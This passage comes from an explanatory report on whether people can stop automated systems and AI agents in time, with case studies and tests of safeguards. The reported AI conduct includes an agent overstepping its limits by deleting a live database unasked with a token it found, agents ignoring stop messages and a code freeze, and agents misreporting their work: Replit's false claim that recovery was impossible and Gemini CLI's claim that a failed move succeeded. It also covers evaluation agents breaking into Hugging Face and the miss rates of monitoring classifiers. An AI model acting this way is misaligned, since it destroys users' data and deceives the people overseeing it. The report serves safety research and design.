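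Hawley and colleagues explain why monitoring is a poor job for a person, though their guide covers automation in general and doesn't reconstruct either shootdown. Even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The person monitoring also has to know what correct behavior looks like, and if designers could specify that completely, a computer could do the monitoring faster and more reliably.

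Operators couldn't return to manual control either, because incoming missiles are too fast for it. Hawley and colleagues conclude that a supervisor must be skilled and have fairly continuous, meaningful involvement with the system. Someone who only waits for a reason to press a veto button doesn't get the necessary practice or involvement.

### Pilots who were expected to respond at once

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March and killed 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down by moving the stabilizer on its tail.

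The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on pilots recognizing the problem and responding correctly. The official guidance assumed "immediate action" but gave no number of seconds. In a chemical plant, engineers would have had to compare the operator's response time with the process safety time.

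Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots didn't get the other warnings it would have set off. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

The pilots on those flights acted quickly. The Ethiopian captain began to correct the first nose-down movement about 3 seconds after it ended. The Indonesian crew responded to more than 20 such movements in 6 minutes, although they didn't fully counter the last few. But neither crew immediately carried out the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off its electric motor. They first used switches that stopped each movement, but this veto lasted only 5 seconds if the sensor reading stayed high, because MCAS then started again.

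A different crew had faced the same fault on the Indonesian plane's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the motor. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight, which the crew completed. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched the motor off. Doing so stopped further movements but did not undo the earlier ones, so the plane was still badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest the motor was on again shortly before impact, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

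The NTSB concluded from preliminary accident data that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots. It recommended testing assumptions about pilots against all the alerts a fault could cause, and designing displays that show which action is most urgent. Its chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, described a gap between the assumptions and what the crews had experienced. A test of an agent's stop button would have the same flaw if the testers faced one clear error and nothing else needed their attention.

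### Amazon's server-removal command

On February 28, 2017, an Amazon engineer tried to remove a few servers from S3, a storage service that many websites depend on. Amazon reported that the engineer was following an established procedure but entered part of a command incorrectly. The command removed many more servers than intended, including some that S3 needed to find and store files. Amazon had to restart two major parts of the service, and full recovery took more than four hours.

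Amazon didn't publish how long the removal took, but it concluded that the tool had allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly. It made the tool slower and prevented it from taking any part of the service below its minimum capacity.

A slower tool gives an engineer time to stop a mistake. In a hypothetical case, an engineer means to remove 5 servers but types 500. If the tool removes them all at once, the engineer has no time to veto the command. If it removes one every 30 seconds, the whole job takes over four hours, and an engineer who notices the mistake after the tenth server can stop the tool before it removes the other 490.

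The outage also kept Amazon from updating the status of individual services on its public status page for about two hours, because the page relied on S3. The fuel-storage standards rule out this kind of dependence between a warning and the system it covers.

### Lessons from single cases

One accident is enough to refute a claim that people will always stop the software in time, but it doesn't show how often they fail. Investigators rarely write a long report when someone reads an odd email and fixes the problem. The Indonesian plane's previous flight is an exception, and on its own it would have made Boeing's assumption look reasonable.

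Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's 97 emails are easy to pick out now, but the SEC doesn't report how many similar messages staff received on ordinary days. If there were hundreds, telling staff to read them all might not have helped. The SEC says a second person checking the installation could have averted the loss, which is plausible but can't be tested with a single case.

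The most common remedy in these cases is a limit that somebody sets in advance and a machine enforces. The market access rule, the trading pauses and Amazon's minimum capacity all work this way. Such limits suit harms that can be measured, for example by dollars at risk, a price change or the number of servers remaining.

The Patriot and 737 MAX investigators emphasized the people more. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control. A simple numerical limit can't determine whether a radar track is a plane or a missile.

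## Case reports of agents that people did not stop in time

Official investigators reconstructed Knight Capital's losses and the 737 MAX crashes, but when an AI agent destroys data, the public account usually comes from the person who lost the data or the company that sold the tool. These accounts are less precise and less neutral, though most give the times of enough events to estimate when the veto window opened and closed.

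### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent deleted his company's live database on April 24, 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found mismatched login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files. The volume was at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, so the agent needed an access token, a long password that programs use. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to manage web addresses and had not realized that it also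 allowed deletions.

| Time | Event | Could PocketOS stop or undo the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, April 24 | The agent looks for a token and finds one | Yes, if somebody was reading the log |
| That afternoon | One call deletes the live database, and its backups go too | For nine seconds at most |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X | No |
| Saturday, April 25 | Renters arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them | No |
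| Monday, April 27 | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data | Only Railway could |

Crane doesn't explain exactly what the nine seconds covers, so people may have had less than nine seconds to stop the agent. The agent's search for a token could have warned them earlier, but Crane doesn't mention whether anyone was watching or whether Cursor was supposed to ask before running commands. A permission prompt might not have been enough either, because the command identified the volume only by a long code. A careful reader would have seen that the command deleted something, but not that it deleted the live database.

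Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its web dashboard, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But its programming interface (API), which scripts and agents use, deleted volumes immediately. If the API had allowed the same 48 hours, Crane would have had more than 47 hours left to undo the deletion when he raised the alarm.

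Crane couldn't undo the deletion himself, but Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full. The recovery came too late to help a rental company that had faced a line of customers two days earlier.

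Railway then applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions. It also delayed the deletion of backups, because the API call had made them look unavailable to the customer.

### How much of the cause was the agent?

Another Railway customer lost a database through the same API call eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) explained that two volumes were in conflict and the database wouldn't start. The customer deleted one of them on April 13, which turned out to hold the live data. The post doesn't mention an agent, although one could have helped write the command.

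A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, that the documentation had warned of this, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. Railway's staff therefore knew about the gap before the PocketOS accident. The thread doesn't mention a recovery. Railway later recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of deletion, so it may have been able to help the earlier customer too, though the two cases could have differed in ways the thread doesn't show.

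The PocketOS loss required both the agent and the interface, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. Crane would presumably have refused if the agent had asked first, and he could have undone the deletion if the API had allowed 48 hours. It is more useful to compare how many losses each change would have prevented. A 48-hour delay would probably have prevented both the PocketOS loss and the forum customer's, whereas a more careful agent would have prevented only the first, assuming the forum customer acted without an agent.

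That makes the interface the better place for a fix, but the agent still matters. The forum customer wanted to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS wanted to delete any volume. Agents that make destructive calls on their own initiative will cause accidents through a dangerous interface more often than people would.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), which announced the new delay, gives a different reason for treating agents as a special risk: "A human hesitates before a bad command." But the customer on April 13 picked the wrong volume, either without hesitating or despite hesitating.

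The access token also contributed. In sungkhum's later forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user suggested that customers would be fine if they didn't leave such tokens in a random file. But Crane wrote that he would never have stored the token there if he had known what it could do, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab disagreed, listing tokens that work for only one workspace or project, but conceded that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

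Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the rules didn't stop the agent. Crane concludes that the limits have to be built into the systems an agent calls, where it can't ignore them.

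### OpenClaw: stop messages that didn't stop it

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using it to sort her email. She asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting email anyway.

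Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the chat, which shows the minute of each message. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to clear out old email. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and, according to Tom's Hardware, killed the processes there.

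The window had opened by 6:00, when Yue could see that something was wrong. It closed for each email as the agent deleted it, but stayed open for the rest of the inbox until the agent finished. Yue objected about a minute after asking her question, which was quick by the standards of the earlier experiments. Some of the commands moved email to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore some of it.

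OpenClaw's developers changed its code shortly after the incident, and the change suggests why Yue's messages failed. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the program had recognized a stop request only if the whole message was the command "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. If Yue's copy used this list, "stop" would have halted the agent, but "STOP OPENCLAW" would not have.

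The new code added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The OpenClaw (2026) release notes also list "do not do that". These phrases match Yue's three messages almost word for word, though the developers don't mention her in either place.

A message that isn't on the list goes to the agent as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a documentation page from later in the year, the program checks for such messages only between steps and doesn't interrupt a tool call already running. Under some settings, the messages wait until the whole job is finished. One of the agent's commands included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. If that loop ran inside a single tool call, a queued message would have had to wait for it to end.

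OpenClaw now publishes about 20 English phrases that stop a task, but a phrase still works only if it is the entire message. This keeps "stop by the bank tomorrow" from halting the agent, but a frightened user who types "please stop deleting my email" could still fail to stop it. A separate button avoids the problem of wording. Replit's *Message Queue* documentation describes a Pause button that stops the work of Replit's agent and bypasses any queued messages.

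Yue's large inbox triggered *compaction*, in which the program surrounding the model summarizes older parts of a long record so that the model can keep working. Yue thought the agent lost her instruction to wait because the summary left it out.

She had set up management by consent, but it existed only as a sentence in the agent's record. Once that sentence was gone, the agent acted unless she objected, and she received no notice of the change. This resembles the mode errors in Ruff and Calhoun's drone experiments.

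Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) summarizes a news report that Yue had come to trust the agent after using it on a small test inbox. That test wouldn't have revealed the problem if the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Her explanation is plausible but unproven, since an agent can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its record.

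Suppose the agent deleted two emails a second and Yue reached the Mac mini at 6:04, three minutes after her first objection. In those three minutes it would have deleted 360 emails, or 36 at a tenth of the speed. Even at the higher speed, the agent was slow enough that a working stop command would have saved nearly all of them. A program that required her approval before each deletion would have made the stop command unnecessary.

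### Replit: a false report that recovery was impossible

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, tried it and posted about it almost daily. He declared a freeze, which meant that the agent should make no more changes without permission.

The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reprints The Register's report on Lemkin, a Replit user. On July 17, Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day, he complained that it was inventing data and hiding bugs. He later found his database apparently gone and wrote that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it since his last session. The agent confirmed that it had deleted the database. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue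 during code freeze*, the agent reported that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

By the agent's account, the deletion took seconds. Lemkin seems to have been away, so he learned of it too late to stop it. The agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version, but on July 19 he reported that the rollback had worked.

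The agent's false report could have done lasting damage, because some actions can be undone only for a limited time. If the data had been restorable for only 48 hours and Lemkin had believed the agent for three days, he would have lost a database he could have saved. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known what he later learned.

Jack Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, compares this with an accident involving Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text window. A user asked it to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. It then looked in the old folder, found it empty and reported that this part of the job was done, so the user didn't discover the error until they looked for the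 files.

When the user asked for them back, the agent searched for a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly argues that the misunderstanding that leads an agent to cause damage also makes it bad at repairing it, so recovery shouldn't depend on the agent. In Lemkin's case, that would have meant checking Replit's list of saved versions, or asking its staff, before accepting that the data was gone.

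Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases should prevent some deletions even if the agent ignores a freeze. Lemkin had complained on July 20 that there was no way to enforce a freeze, and said that Replit's agent broke it again seconds after he posted the complaint.

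### OpenAI and Hugging Face: weeks of warnings

The largest case lasted far longer. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its models' cybersecurity abilities, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

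| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide the evaluation doesn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later restarts evaluations |
| July 8 | The main activity leading to the intrusion begins |
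| July 11–13 | The intrusion into Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check on its own data |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping evaluation runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

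OpenAI had about six weeks after the first observations, and two weeks after the June alert, to prevent the intrusion by stopping the work. In early July, it could have kept the evaluations off instead of resuming them after the repairs.

Individual agents worked much faster than this calendar suggests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events, and the intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend. Spread evenly over 48 hours, that is about one event every 10 seconds. Nobody could have judged each event in turn, but a single decision to halt the evaluation would have made that unnecessary.

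The warnings didn't lead to that decision. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board the agents were using or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. In terms of the earlier formula, a signal appeared and somebody noticed it, but the people who could have acted didn't recognize it as a reason to stop.

OpenAI admits that some early signals could have prompted a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". The signals would have been harder to recognise at the time because staff would have expected some suspicious activity during a test of the models' hacking ability. How reasonable the June decision was depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The same applies to the response to the 97 emails at Knight Capital.

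OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until nine days after July 11, a week after the peak ended. Hugging Face acted faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

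### When more time would have helped

These failures call for different remedies, which becomes clear if everyone involved had been given twice as much time.

| Kind of failure | Example | Time available | Likely effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable window | PocketOS | Nine seconds at most | Little, since 18 seconds is still very short |
| A window with no working stop | OpenClaw | At least three minutes | Fewer emails lost before Yue reached the computer |
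| A window nobody used | OpenAI | Two weeks after the June alert | Probably none, since staff had already decided not to stop |

PocketOS needed a veto window thousands of times longer, or a block on the deletion. Yue needed a stop command that worked from her phone. OpenAI's staff needed a reason to treat the alert differently, such as a rule that an evaluation stays halted until somebody explains the activity. That rule would also halt harmless evaluations, which may be why on-call staff had the choice.

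The Replit case doesn't fit neatly into one row. Lemkin had no usable window for stopping the deletion. He had a long window for undoing it, but the agent's false report nearly persuaded him not to try. The category of the PocketOS loss also depends on whether we consider Crane's window or Railway's, since Railway could still recover the data after Crane could not.

### Which accidents become public

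Fortune (2026) reported that Yue's post had close to 10 million views. The story was newsworthy partly because her job is to make AI safe. The customer on the forum who lost a live database on April 13 got one reply from a Railway employee.

Public databases have the same imbalance. The AI Incident Database (2026) added Yue's case almost four months later and lists one news report for it. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects cases automatically from news sources, so it would be unlikely to pick up a forum thread, even if an agent had sent the command.

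The OECD's entries can also distort the cases they describe. The machine-written summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours was how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. The summary names the agent and the model but doesn't mention Railway, the access token or the lack of a delay. A researcher who counted causes from summaries like this would attribute many incidents to faulty agents and few to faulty interfaces.

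Successful stops rarely become news. Suppose users try to stop 1,000 harmful actions, succeed 990 times, and post about half of the failures. The public would see about five. It would also see about five if users had tried to stop only 20 actions and failed 10 times. These cases therefore can't show how often people stop agents in time, or which of the three kinds of failure is most common. Reporting probably also favors sudden losses, since a loss that takes nine seconds is more newsworthy than records that an agent gradually corrupted over a month.

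The people telling these stories also have a stake in them. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted, and Railway sells hosting to customers who use agents. Their accounts are most convincing where they agree. Both describe a single call, an overly powerful token and no way for Crane to undo the deletion.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, but only the events of July 7 to 13. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the eventual recognition of the problem, so the public account of how OpenAI missed those warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

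## Tests of automatic checks, delays and undo

To measure how well the proposed remedies work, which case reports can't show, researchers can give agents tasks with known dangers and count the harmful actions that get through. They have done this for automatic checks, which allow or block each action before it runs, and for undo, which repairs damage afterwards. There are fewer tests of added delays, which give a person longer to object.

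### How auto mode sorts an agent's calls

Auto mode is the automatic check in Claude Code that blocked far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. It lets many calls run without judging them. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes three groups:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do calls that the user's own rules allow, unless a rule is so broad that it would let any program run.
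2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them under version control.
3. All other calls go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. These include shell commands, web requests and the launch of subagents.

The classifier, instructed to lean toward blocking, first gives a one-word answer. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer determines whether the call runs. Most calls pass the first check, so few are delayed by the slower second one.

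The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and the results because they may contain hidden instructions. This makes the classifier a more independent check than an agent's written plan, which shares the agent's mistakes. But the classifier also lacks some useful facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

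After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and prompts the user. If the agent is running from a script with no user to prompt, the program ends the run.

Anthropic designed the classifier to block an agent that gets a login error and starts searching files for other access tokens. PocketOS's agent, which ran in a different product, did much the same before it deleted the database. A check that worked as intended could have stopped the agent when it started searching, before the nine-second deletion began.

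### Error rates from 7% to 81%

Anthropic's March 2026 results show what the second stage gains and loses:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower judgment reduces false blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 ordinary calls. Each false block usually makes the agent retry once. But with the slower judgment, the check also misses more than twice as many overreaching actions.

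The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

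Later tests gave very different figures. Besides the tester study, Anthropic reported in August on a trial with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

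In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on harder cases. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk wasn't. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Of the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

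These results are consistent, because the right response to an ambiguous request depends on what the user meant, while a plainly dangerous command is dangerous regardless of intent. Ji and colleagues published in April, so their figures don't cover the August improvements. Still, a company whose staff write vague requests should expect a miss rate well above 7%.

### Judging what a command does

A check that reads only the text of a command can miss what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that tells a project to clean up and rebuild itself. A file in each project defines what "clean" means, so the same command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

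The CAPER system tries a command before deciding whether to keep the result. It saves a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and lists what changed. A separate language model compares the list with the user's request. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

| Share of tasks that ended in harm | No approval | Auto mode | CAPER |
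|---|---|---|---|
| 682 tasks with various dangers | 19.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool | 71.6% | 62.7% | 7.8% |

The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models, so its column doesn't measure the product as Anthropic supplies it. They also built the second set of tasks themselves. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The approving model blocked 61.8% of the twins at least once when it was given only text, compared with 1% with the list of effects.

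The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the isolated workspace added about half a second per allowed command. Together, these delays would add roughly 12 minutes to a task with 200 commands. A person who spent 15 seconds on each prompt would add 50 minutes.

CAPER can undo only effects that stay inside the workspace, so it cuts off network access. It can report that a command tried to contact a payment service, but not what the service would have done.

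### Rules that react in milliseconds

A judgment made in three seconds is quick, but a machine can act much faster. *Agentic RDZ* (Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two speeds in a radio experiment. A 5G transmitter shared frequencies with a simulated satellite ground station, and the researchers deliberately changed the transmitter's settings until it caused too much interference.

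A group of AI agents took a median of 73.74 seconds over ten trials to measure the signal, work out the cause, choose which frequencies to give up, apply the change and measure again. A fixed rule took 0.14 milliseconds of computing to compare the interference with a limit and select a response prepared in advance. The whole response takes longer because the rule runs only every 100 milliseconds. The design allows 200 milliseconds from measurement to action, which is about 370 times faster than the agents' median.

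With their extra time, the agents found a change that ended the violation in all ten trials and kept 76% of the experiment's capacity, whereas the conventional procedure would have shut the experiment down. The design uses both the fixed rule and the agents, so the rule can protect the ground station while the agents look for a less disruptive solution. Another fixed program recalculates the effect of every change the agents propose and rejects any that would break the limit.

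The fast rule works because interference can be measured against an agreed maximum. Software companies have no such measure for mistakes like picking the wrong customer, so they reserve fixed rules for actions they almost never want. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid commands such as recursive deletes, which erase a folder and everything in it, and leave the rest to auto mode. Auto mode now also has a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, including sending company secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

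### Four ways to add time

A designer can also leave the decision to the person and give her more time to make it. The arguments for this come mostly from arithmetic and accidents, because published tests with agents are hard to find.

*Soft deletion* hides data and erases it only after a set period, such as Railway's 48 hours. The hidden data takes up storage, and keeping it can conflict with a promise to erase a customer's data at once. Soft deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites the data with wrong values.

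*Scheduled execution* delays an action until a set time. If an agent writes 400 customer emails at 2 p.m. for release at 4 p.m., the user has two hours to cancel them, but every correct email goes out two hours late.

A *rate limit* caps how many operations an agent carries out in a given time. With a limit of one operation every two seconds, the supervisor who needed 30 seconds to respond could stop the earlier job of 100 operations after 15 operations. The same limit would lengthen a correct job of 10,000 operations from 33 minutes to more than five and a half hours. It also wouldn't slow a single call that deletes a whole database.

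A *staged rollout* applies a change to a small group first. An agent with 10,000 customer records to update might change 20, wait an hour, change 500, wait again and then do the rest. A mistake that someone finds during the first wait affects only 20 customers. To catch a mistake that early, the first 20 records have to resemble the rest, as with checking the first 20 changes in a batch, and the mistake has to show within the hour.

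An approval can also go out of date during any of these waits. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) tested a remedy on scripted cases, including 15 in which an approval was valid at first but not later. A program that checked only at the time of approval let all 15 actions cause harm. A program that tied each approval to the facts behind it held 14 of the actions and compensated for the other one after it had taken effect. The second program also required more human attention. In one case it held a harmless payment because the amount had changed, even though the new amount was within the permitted limit.

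### A delay needs someone to use it

Suppose an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the hosting company keeps the data for 48 hours. The staff can undo the deletion until 6 p.m. on Sunday. If they discover the loss on Monday morning, they are too late to use this window, even though it was 8,640 times as long as a 20-second response requires.

In the earlier formula, a longer window raises only the chance of responding in time, so a person still has to receive a warning and recognize the problem.

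A designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. A scheduled email still goes out and soft-deleted data still disappears, so a harmful action goes ahead unless someone stops it. *Right to History* (2026) and *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describe systems that instead hold a risky action for a person's approval and cancel it if no answer comes within a set time. This form of management by consent protects a user who has gone home, but she may find in the morning that the agent's work stopped soon after she left.

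*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a research system that records whether someone is waiting to respond each time an agent pauses. If nobody is, the agent can stop instead of running up costs. A veto system could use the same record to switch from acting unless vetoed to acting only with approval when the supervisor disconnects, though an open screen doesn't prove that the supervisor is looking at it.

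### Holding only the steps in dispute

Delays are less disruptive if a dispute over one step doesn't stop the whole job. Suppose an agent is updating a price list, emailing customers the new prices and fixing typos on a help page. If the user questions the prices, the program could hold the price list and the email while the agent keeps fixing the typos.

*NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of selective withdrawal, includes a subtler case with three actions. The agent must suspend the first because it relies on evidence that turns out to be invalid. The second could rely on the same evidence, but it can go ahead because a separate source that is still valid also supports it. The third is unrelated to the evidence and also continues. Suspending an action stops only the steps that haven't run yet, so it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

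*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how an agent can keep working while a call is on hold. The tool returns a message that the call needs confirmation and estimates the wait. The agent moves on to other tasks and receives a notice when the person decides.

The hard part is knowing which steps depend on one another. If the help page quotes the old price, for example, the agent shouldn't edit it during the dispute. *BoardroomAI* (2026), a system in which several agents prepare a decision together, redoes only the parts that a person's correction affects, but starts over if its confidence in the dependencies is low or the correction affects too much of the work.

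*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five could pause for approval before an action, but in all five, another action running in parallel could take effect during the pause, so the user's refusal came too late to prevent it. When language models ran the agents, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw did not show up.

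Khan's repair sends every action with outside effects through a separate program, which also holds the parallel action. The repair adds about a millisecond per change, but it works only if no action can bypass that program. Both approval and rejection need testing. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four published workflows in the automation tool n8n carried out protected actions after a person had pressed Reject.

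### What a booking agent can and can't take back

Compensating actions, such as canceling a booking, are one form of undo. Another is a *snapshot*, a saved state of a system that someone can restore. A *transaction* groups several changes so that they become final together or not at all.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that books a holiday by reserving a hotel, a car and a flight, then emails the traveler a confirmation. Suppose the airline rejects the flight after the email goes out, and the agent has also pasted the password for the company's travel account into the email.

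| Result of the agent's work | Restoring a snapshot | Running compensating actions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the agent's own files | Reverses them | Can reverse them one by one |
| Hotel and car reservations | Leaves both in place | Cancels them, perhaps for a fee |
| Confirmation email | Leaves it in the traveler's inbox | Can only send a correction |
| Password in the email | Leaves it exposed | Can replace the password, but can't recover data someone has already copied |

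The snapshot can restore the company's computer, and the compensating actions work for services that allow cancellation. Neither can erase what the traveler remembers or a stranger's copy of the data. Shi and DiFranzo similarly note that reverting a file doesn't retract a software release that users have already downloaded. They want designers to describe undo by its consequences rather than by the command it reverses.

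Atomix avoids the problem with the email by holding it until everything else succeeds. It lets the reservations run immediately, because the agent needs real confirmation numbers, and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

In a test with 500 emails that should never have gone out, an agent with no protection sent all 500. Compensation let 400 through, and restoring a checkpoint and running the steps again let 200 through. Holding the emails stopped all 500. Every method also delivered another 500 valid emails. When the researchers mislabeled the email tool so that the program didn't hold its emails, 300 of the bad ones went out. As with the drone countdown, someone has to identify the irreversible actions in advance.

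Atomix checks whether the sequence is complete but doesn't check what the email says, so if the airline accepts the flight, the program releases the password along with the confirmation. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for such leaks. The system keeps local changes in a private copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox and records which information went into each one. It can therefore trace a message back to a log that contained a secret, even if the agent has since summarized the log.

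In its test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harm became final, while a set of existing defenses stopped 14. Its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. Tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, but that figure excludes the time spent waiting for approvals, which users would probably notice most.

### How often recovery works

Many rollback systems appeared in 2025 and 2026, but *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, complained that researchers couldn't tell whether any of them worked under realistic faults. Tests since then have had mixed results.

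Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail during customer-service tasks. An agent using the Atomix software finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. Returning to a checkpoint and retrying did about as well, at 16 of 30 (53%), while six other methods succeeded 7% of the time or less. Atomix adds only microseconds per call, but a developer has to write about 17 lines of code for each tool. If a task includes two irreversible actions and the second fails, Atomix can't undo the first.

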